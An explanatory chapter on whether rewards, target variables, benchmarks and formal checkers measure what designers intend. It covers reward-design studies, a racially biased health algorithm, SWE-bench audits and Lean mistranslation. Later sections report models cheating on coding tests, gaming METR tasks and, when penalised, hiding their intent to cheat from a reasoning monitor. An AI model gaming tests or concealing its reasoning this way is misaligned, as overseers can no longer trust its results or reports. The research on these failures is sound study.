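The other warning sign is a reward function that the designer has adjusted repeatedly until the agent behaves well. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

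Booth and colleagues tested whether the ranking of reward functions depends on the learning algorithm's settings. They used a small grid world in which an agent must avoid hunger but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents spent not hungry. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The old and new rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained on one reward function did several times better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99.

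Another experiment compared four learning algorithms on 107 handwritten reward functions. All of the functions stated the task correctly for at least the easy layouts of the grid, but how well they worked with one algorithm correlated at only −0.08 to 0.25 with how well they worked with another. A correct reward function can therefore work badly with one algorithm and well with another, so a disappointing trial run is poor evidence that the reward function is wrong.

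They also watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Each earned $40, plus a $10 bonus if their agent was in the top ten.

When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions led to the right behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of participants had written a reward function that didn't capture the task in every layout. Most had scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best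 policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step there and might become thirsty on the way to the food. In the smaller grid, the longest walk takes nine steps, with a 10% chance of thirst at each, so the agent would arrive without thirst, and therefore able to eat, only about 39% of the time. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

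Booth and colleagues also judged that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward functions, meaning that a function the participant had tried and abandoned did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, and the study covers a single grid world whose true goal was known. The failures to state the task are harder to dismiss, because the task was so simple.

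Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the agent learn. The parcel company would keep the first version fixed, use it to score finished robots, and let engineers adjust only the second. Knox and colleagues would let designers revise the first version only when an agent's behaviour reveals something new about what people want.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

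If even experts write rewards that fit only some layouts, designers could build agents that expect this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants. The agent infers which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one for the environments they had in mind, then plans cautiously given those possibilities.

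In the paper's example, a designer called Alice specifies rewards for a robot through its terrain detectors, and the robot later encounters lava. The detectors weren't designed for lava, so the reward they produce there is arbitrary. Alice wrote the reward for terrain without lava and would have written the same one whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, so the robot can't infer her preference from it. The parcel robot could reason the same way about a newly flooded corridor. The short route through it earns 40 points if the flood is harmless, but might earn −960 if the flood destroys the robot. The long route earns 34 either way, so a cautious robot takes it.

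This method helps with things that were absent when the designer wrote the reward, but it can do harm when the designer overlooked something that was present. If people were already sitting along the office route, the robot would take the missing penalty as evidence that disturbing them didn't matter. A cautious robot may also avoid a new carpet as it would a flood, because neither was there when the designer wrote the reward.

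Two later methods use more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and a program infers a common reward from them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments likely to expose a fault and shows them to the designer. With a simulated designer, this worked better than choosing environments at random or picking the ones that looked hardest. In one useful test, the reward caused the automated car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

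### Writing the assumptions down

Some omissions become apparent only when people outside the design team can see what the system optimises. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes that designers write a document for this purpose and update it for as long as the system is in use. The document has six parts, and the last column of the table applies them to the parcel robot.

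| Part | What the designers write down | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward applies, whom to contact | Nobody is responsible for complaints |
| Optimisation intent | The goal in words, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, known failures | The goal mentions disturbance but the reward doesn't |
| Institutional interface | Whose job the system takes over, whom it affects, how people can contest its decisions | Nobody consulted the receptionist |
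| Implementation | How the team chose and weighted the terms, how it measures them, what the model leaves out | The penalty of 1 point was a guess |
| Evaluation | The tests, the standards to meet, and reasons to trust the results | All the trials took place at night |
| System maintenance | Dates for review, events that trigger an earlier one, a log of changes | Staff have begun to avoid the robot's corridor |

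Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to prepare one such report. It raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the company take it offline and who could veto its use. Their paper also includes reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These examples illustrate the format but do not test whether filling in a report helps designers find more faults. Filling one in can prompt designers to ask who is affected, but it gives them no way to check that their answer is complete.

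### Rewards written and reviewed by language models

Language models can now do the engineer's trial and error by writing and revising reward functions as code, and other models can review the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. A model reads a description of the task and usually the simulator's source code, then proposes several reward functions. Each method trains an agent on every proposed function, and the model uses the results to revise the best one.

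Checks before training catch only some faults. In one run, a model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button, and all eight passed verification. The agents trained on the best succeeded 89% of the time, and those trained on the worst never did. A method called CARD uses a more demanding check, which tests whether a new reward ranks recordings of successful attempts above failed ones. This check resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It can catch a reward that favours failure, but not one that ignores harm a robot does while completing its task.

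To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for robot arms handling objects (0.78), but weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

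A designer can check a reward function by writing a deliberately bad policy and looking at its score, which requires no training and no true reward. On the benchmark's humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two absurd policies written by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much, so the benchmark's own rewards were part of the problem.

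There is little evidence that a reviewing model would catch such omissions. One of the methods replaces the benchmark score with the judgement of a model that looks at still images of the robot, and its results were less consistent on the patient-care and humanoid tasks. The researchers suspect that success on those tasks depends on things images don't show well, such as force. During the study, a model also scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and people noticed the problem only when they inspected the recordings. The study is small, with two raters who were both involved in the project. It also measures how the trained robots behave, so it does not test whether a model that reads a reward function would notice a missing term.

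The researchers recommend giving a reviewing model the measurements that determine success, such as speed for a task about speed. In the itching arm example, someone would first have to realise that force is one of those measurements.

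## Does the target variable measure what it is named after?

Many AI systems are supervised models, which have a target variable instead of a reward function. Somebody chooses the variable, and the model learns from past examples to predict it. Suppose the parcel company wants to predict which staff the robot annoys and uses complaints as the target. The model could predict complaints almost perfectly and still miss the receptionist, who is annoyed every day and never complains.

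### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used tool. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

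Ideally, such software would estimate how much each patient would gain from the programme. That is hard because nobody observes the same patient both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most. The developers used cost to represent need, and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims. They did not give it the patient's race.

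The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

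Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced this difference more accurately. To explain the difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to lower trust and worse treatment within the health system.

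To see how much the target mattered, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
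| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these targets might have looked reasonable during planning, and the three models performed fairly similarly on all three outcomes. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally healthy.

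The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the gap. The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect measure of need, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who struggle to see a doctor may therefore look healthier than they are on this measure too.

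### Constructs and operationalisations

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) analyses such cases with concepts from the social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as health need, teacher effectiveness or socioeconomic status. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns observable data into a number for the construct. The simplest kind of operationalisation is a proxy. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary to represent an employee's quality, which would build existing pay gaps into the measure.

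Using income as a proxy for socioeconomic status assumes at least that status depends only on income and that the income records are right. Either assumption can fail without the other. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system needed people's monthly income but added up the wages they received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

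Researchers test an operationalisation for reliability and validity. Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree when the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Medical costs could have a milder version of this problem, because a single operation can make one year expensive for a patient whose needs are otherwise steady. A reliable measure can still be invalid. If Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients every year, cost will understate their needs every year.

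### Seven tests of cost as a measure of need

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven forms, and the health algorithm does well on some of them.

Measurements have face validity if they look plausible. Predicted cost meets this test because people with expensive care are usually sicker than people with cheap care. The test is weak, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a starting point.

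An operationalisation has content validity if it captures the whole construct and nothing else. First, the developers must state how they understand the construct, which they did by equating benefit with need. Second, the operationalisation must include only relevant observations. Cost fails this requirement because it reflects access to care as well as health. Third, the assumed relationship between the measure and the construct must hold. Ranking patients by cost assumes that a dollar of spending indicates the same amount of need in every patient, which the $1,801 difference contradicts.

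A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other, already validated measurements of the same construct. Costs and chronic conditions are highly correlated, so cost would probably pass as a measure of need if a researcher looked only at the overall correlation. The choice of comparison also matters, because agreement among cost predictors gives no evidence that any of them measures need. The Society of Actuaries, for example, evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

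Discriminant validity concerns whether the measurements also capture some other construct. Jacobs and Wallach note that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, fewer than racial health disparities would lead one to expect. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because Black patients made up only about 12% of the records. The comparison of equally sick patients is much stronger evidence, because it shows that cost varies with something other than illness.

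Predictive validity is the extent to which measurements predict relevant things left out of the operationalisation. The usual test in machine learning instead checks how well a model predicts its own target on new data. The health algorithm passed that test. But a measure of need should also predict blood pressure and blood sugar equally well for both groups, and the two groups differed in both at the same predicted cost.

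Measurements have hypothesis validity if they support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct. In this hospital, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients had 1.20, but their average risk scores were at the 52nd and 50th percentiles, respectively. A researcher who used the scores to study health disparities would conclude that the two groups had almost the same needs.

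Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measurements. Here, healthier White patients received places ahead of sicker Black patients, which could widen the health differences that had helped produce the data.

A team could have run most of these checks before selling the software. But the checks require data beyond the target variable, and someone has to think of comparing patients by race and health.

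### How teams choose a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a data science team choosing a target under ordinary business pressure. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large US company, called DataVector in the paper. A subsidiary sold car dealers "leads", the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and asked the team to improve the quality of these leads.

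The staff first agreed that a good lead was one a dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, and the team ended up defining a lead's quality by whether the person's score was above 500.

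Even this target was hard to predict. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, which contains the threshold, and models did little better there than a coin toss. The company eventually halted the project. A business analyst later attributed the failure to the difficulty of separating different kinds of bad credit, although nobody had set out to separate them.

The versions would also have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer, while the threshold would have excluded people with scores below 500 even if dealers had financed similar people before. But matching would have copied the dealers' existing biases, which the threshold might have reduced. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated these ethical differences and chose based on cost and the available data. They studied this single project because the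 work of formulating the problem was easy to see in it, though they observed similar dynamics in others.

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern more widely by interviewing 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. "Bricolage" means making something from whatever is at hand. These data scientists usually started with data collected for another purpose, rather than starting with a construct and then collecting data to fit it, as textbooks describe.

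Participants weighed five criteria: validity, predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target required, and portability, or how easily it would transfer to other places. Validity was often the most flexible criterion. One participant abandoned projects whose AU-ROC fell below 0.7. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Validity has no comparable number, so people can more easily lower that standard without noticing.

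One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, they switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the model. Performance improved, but partly because the inputs and the target overlapped. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and said they would be stricter in a clinic.

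Working this way also exposed faults that people had missed when planning. A team scoring essays adopted the standard accuracy measure in its field and found that the resulting model almost never gave the top mark, which frustrated students who submitted dozens of drafts. A data scientist working on animal diseases revised a definition with a vet 20 to 30 times, checking each version for misclassified animals. Another data scientist stopped a project on coeliac disease, even though the model's accuracy was good, after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the model was meant for everyone at the clinic.

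Guerdan and colleagues therefore oppose making teams fix the target before they see data. They suggest setting a minimum standard for each criterion at the start, so that a team can change its target but has to notice when the change reduces validity. The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional networks, so the study shows how such trade-offs happen but is weak evidence of how often they do.

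### Traps in abstraction

A valid target can still be the wrong thing to study if the model leaves out the people around it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) names five traps that come from treating fairness as a property of software apart from its social context. Three of them directly concern what a formal representation includes.

The framing trap is failing to model the whole system in which fairness matters. In the hospital, the algorithm's scores were only part of that system, because doctors made the final decisions about enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the doctors corrected the bias and found that they changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores.

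The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it does not fit. A prediction of cost may help an insurer set a budget but be a poor guide for a nurse deciding who gets ten free places. The formalism trap is assuming that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. People may dispute what fairness means, and it can depend on the procedure as well as the result. The other two traps are overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people around it, and overlooking that the best solution may involve no technology.

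One objection is that these traps help people identify problems more than fix them. To avoid the framing trap, the online course text *Science and Technology Studies* recommends including "all relevant components and actors", but deciding what is relevant was the original difficulty, as it was with Savage's small worlds. The traps are more useful as prompts for particular checks. In *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems*, Nolan turns the framing trap into the question of whether the outcome variable is a proxy for the outcome people want. Asking that question would have flagged the cost target, though finding a better one still took medical knowledge and new data.

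### Benchmarks for generative AI

A benchmark score, too, measures something unobservable, such as reasoning or safety. In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) recommend separating four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition of one of those meanings. The instrument is the set of questions and scoring rules, and the measurements are the results it produces. In a 2024 version of the argument, they observe that machine learning researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument.

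The name of the benchmark GLUE, released in 2018, is broader than what the benchmark measures. GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but its nine tasks use single English sentences or short pairs of texts. For example, a model must decide whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. A high score gives little evidence that the model can follow a long document, hold a conversation or understand Swahili. GLUE has better content validity as a measure of how well a model classifies short English texts.

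Writing down the systematised concept would let people object to it before anyone builds the test. Wallach and colleagues argue that this brings in people with other expertise, since a teacher can dispute a definition of "good tutoring" without reading the scoring code. Writing the concept down won't catch every fault, because a test based on a sound definition can still contain errors, such as the faulty test cases in some coding benchmarks.

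Researchers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, which adds another measuring instrument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to these judges. If a judge is meant to score helpfulness, giving it the same answer twice tests its reliability. Padding the answer tests whether the score partly measures length. Agreement with a second language model is weaker evidence that the judge measures helpfulness, because both models may give longer answers higher scores.

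### Where validity stays open to dispute

These tests produce different kinds of evidence, and there is no formula for combining them. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study measured students' "academic work ethic" by how far their school grades were above or below what their test scores predicted. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework and less likely to stay at college, which supports the measure. But a student who works nights to support a family might also get lower grades than their test scores predict and leave college early, and few people would call that a poor work ethic.

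Some disputes are about the construct itself, such as fairness. COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system, scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group are arrested again, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 40 are arrested again, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 are. The label is right 80% of the time in each group. But the tool wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested again (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

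Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute are operationalising different understandings of fairness, so more measurement won't settle which is right. It could still expose a problem that their calculations share. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so both calculations will be misleading if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour.

Researchers can also disagree about whether harmful consequences make a measurement invalid. In one of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a designer uses a person's standing height to place a kitchen counter, but the person uses a wheelchair and cannot reach it. One could say that the measurement was valid because it was accurate, and that the designer misused it. Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences as part of validity, because they consider whether a measurement is fit for its use as well as whether it is accurate.

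There is a similar disagreement about what the health algorithm is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable insofar as the programme aimed to save money, although they cite evidence that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. Chronic conditions are a better target if the aim is to help the sickest patients. But neither target may be right for doing the most good with limited places, because some very sick patients have conditions that extra nursing cannot improve. To find out who benefits, a hospital could offer places at random to some eligible patients and compare their health with that of the rest, though it would still have to decide which improvements in health to count.

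## Do tests and machine-checked statements pose the intended problem?

A hospital may never settle whether the target it chose measures patients' need, but a programmer can find out in seconds whether a program passes its tests. Simulators and proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) also give quick, repeatable results. These results concern the formal representation, so people still have to ask whether it poses the problem they meant.

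A checker can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. Suppose the parcel company wants a program that lists parcels in order of floor, and tests it on three parcels for three different floors. A program that drops a parcel whenever two are for the same floor is wrong, but it will pass. A test that also requires alphabetical order within each floor, which nobody asked for, will reject some right solutions. Adding tests makes a wrong solution less likely to pass, but each new test may require something the request left open.

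### Is the Atari benchmark the MDP in the paper?

Reinforcement learning papers usually define an algorithm for an MDP and then run it on a program, which has often been the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The ALE lets an agent play games for the Atari 2600 console. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) examines how well the program matches the mathematics. The code that researchers run departs in all four respects from the obvious mapping, in which the screen is the state, the joystick positions are the actions, the emulated console supplies the transitions and the game's points are the rewards.

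A single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so it fails the Markov requirement for the same reason as Bista's camera image. Standard software therefore gives the agent the last four screens it received (frame stacking). It also repeats each action for four frames (frame skipping) and merges the last two of those frames into one image. The agent thus acts on four snapshots spread over roughly a quarter of a second of play. When Castro varied these settings for DQN, a well-known learning agent, its scores on five games changed substantially. Castro concludes that the benchmark is better described as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer the state from the observations it receives.

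The joystick and its button allow 18 actions, but most libraries offer only the actions that have different effects in a given game, such as 8 in *Phoenix*. People originally played *Pong* and *Breakout* with a paddle that moved smoothly. The ALE replaces this smooth movement with separate moves left and right, which can make the games easier or harder than their designers intended.

DQN also limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same learning settings would work for all games. An agent trained this way cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Given a choice between ten targets worth 1 point each and a single target worth 1,000, it will choose the ten, although the single target is worth a hundred times as many points in the game.

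Some games give the player several lives, and researchers can choose whether losing one ends the episode. If it does, the agent loses all the rewards it could have earned afterwards. Otherwise the same mistake may barely reduce its total reward. The setting that ends the episode is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, and on by default in CleanRL and StableBaselines3. Castro found that it had a large effect on DQN's scores. Two teams that keep their libraries' defaults can therefore train agents on different problems under the same game's name.

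Agents also usually learn with discounted rewards, while papers report the undiscounted total. With γ = 0.99, ten separate points that arrive about 300 steps from now count as about half a point. The agent will give them up for a single immediate point, and its reported score will be nine points lower.

Castro recommends that researchers state how each part of the formalism corresponds to the code, and publish the code, library versions and all settings. They should report the discount factors used in training and evaluation separately, and use the same evaluation discount for every agent they compare. They should also justify the length of an experiment, tune agents on one set of games and evaluate them on another, and analyse results game by game. In Castro's comparison of DQN with a later agent, Rainbow, the ranking depended on which games were included in the average. Castro also recommends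 favouring benchmarks that are well understood, varied, easy to extend and not designed to suit a particular algorithm.

Most of these design choices are sensible, but Castro's experiments on the settings show that a reader who sees only the equations can't tell which problem the agent solved. A proof about an algorithm's behaviour in an MDP may also not apply to the version that plays Atari. The experiments use only one agent, so they don't show that published rankings are wrong.

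### What did the audits of coding benchmarks find?

SWE-bench tests whether an AI system can fix real software. Each problem pairs a bug report from an open-source project with the tests that came with the project's own fix. The system is given the report and the code but not the tests. Those tests made automatic grading convenient, but their writers meant them to check one particular fix, not every possible one.

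In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February audit of 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

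In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation detail. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report does not mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests cover three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

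OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It audited that benchmark too in July, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by an automatic filter |
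| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher; 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The often-quoted 59.4% is therefore the fault rate for OpenAI's sample, not for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The choice of sample also determined which faults OpenAI could find. Problems that a model keeps failing are a good place to look for tests that reject correct solutions, but a test that accepts wrong solutions makes its problem easier to pass, so that problem is less likely to be in such a sample.

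The second audit looked for both errors. Engineers named tests that check too little as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%. The gap suggests that accepting a wrong solution is the harder error to spot. Reviewers also have to judge whether a competent programmer would infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, and the engineers and AI agents did not always agree.

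Faulty tests also limit what a high score can mean. If a system could pass none of the 82 faulty problems by following their descriptions, it could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The best models had reached 80.9%. A system that has seen the answers can exceed that limit, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for, and the model referred in its written reasoning to the later version of the software that introduced the parameter. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems.

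Leaving aside the tasks whose tests check too little, about a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro had faults that would tend to reject correct solutions. If those tasks were impossible, by the same calculation, no model could score much above 77%. But the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have passed some of the faulty tasks by luck, by guessing what the tests required or by remembering the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, according to the news site The Decoder.

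### One model, three time horizons

A system can also pass a test by breaking its rules, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count that result. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
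|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR also says that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

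Two of these estimates depend on an unstated guess about whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it could not have solved any of them, which may be too harsh. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out avoids the guess but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so long tasks were already scarce.

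METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says the review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

### Tests, verifiers and rubrics as rewards

These errors do more damage when a checker's verdict is used as a training reward, because training then reinforces whatever the checker accepts. If the tests rank behaviours differently from the informal problem, they can be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, meaning that a change in behaviour can raise the test score while lowering performance on the intended problem.

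Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied a reasoning model as it was trained on coding tasks and rewarded for passing tests. It learned to pass some tests without doing the work. A second model could often detect this by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers also penalised the incriminating reasoning, and trained for long enough, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that after a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to coding.

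Verifiers that compare a mathematical answer with a known solution can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang et al., 2025) found that rule-based verifiers often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, which held back training. Language models were more accurate verifiers on a fixed set of answers, but some could be made to accept wrong answers, and training against them raised the reward without a matching improvement in the answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will provide a good reward for training.

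Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, researchers can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, got better results on medical and scientific questions by training with rubrics than by training on a single overall grade. But one of their medical tests was also graded with rubrics, so part of the gain may come from training on the same kind of measure used to judge the result.

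### When a correct proof proves the wrong statement

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. It almost never accepts an invalid proof. But it checks the proof only against the theorem as written in code, which somebody first has to translate from words. Language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation.

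Lu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FormalAlign*, use a school exercise as an example. The volume of a cone is a third of its base area times its height. The base area is 30 and the height is 6.5, and the exercise is to show that the volume is 65. A correct Lean version declares that b, h and v are real numbers and makes these assumptions:

0 < b, 0 < h and 0 < v

v = 1/3 × (b × h)

b = 30

h = 13/2

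The statement to prove is v = 65. Lu and colleagues deliberately mistranslate the exercise by declaring the three variables to be integers. Lean accepts the new version without an error, but its integer division drops the remainder, so 1/3 becomes 0 and 13/2 becomes 6. The second assumption now gives v = 0, while the first still requires v to be above 0. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so v = 65 has a short, valid proof, and so does v = 66. Lean is correct to accept these proofs, but they establish nothing about cones.

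We can catch this kind of mistranslation by looking for one set of values that satisfies all the assumptions. If none exists, the theorem is vacuous. But this check misses other faults. In a second example from Lu and colleagues, 7 "ligs" equal 4 "lags" and 9 lags equal 20 "lugs", and the exercise is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. The faulty translation leaves out the ligs at the end, so the statement to prove becomes 80c = 63, where c is the value of one lug. The assumptions are consistent, since c could be 1, but then 80c is 80 and the statement is false. A prover could work on it forever, and it would be unfair to reject the prover as weak at mathematics because it failed.

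The most troublesome mistranslations are provable statements that differ slightly from the original. *CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of translating "all eigenvalues are 1" as "the determinant is 1". A matrix with eigenvalues 2 and ½ satisfies the second condition but not the first. If the mistake is in the conclusion, the proof may be sound and substantial but establish only a weaker theorem.

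### How do researchers check the translation?

Peng and colleagues have human reviewers check the code against a list of criteria. The code must include every condition in the problem, even unstated ones such as a nonzero denominator, and each variable must range over the right kind of number. The conclusion must match the problem's goal, so proving that a solution exists is not enough if the goal is to find its value. The order of "for every" and "there exists" must also match, since "every door has a key that opens it" does not mean that one key opens every door. Other criteria concern whether the code captures the problem's central idea and keeps the proof about as hard as the original.

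A test of how well language models apply such criteria used 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations. The table shows some of the results, including those for two models trained further with rewards for agreeing with experts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong translations accepted | Right translations rejected |
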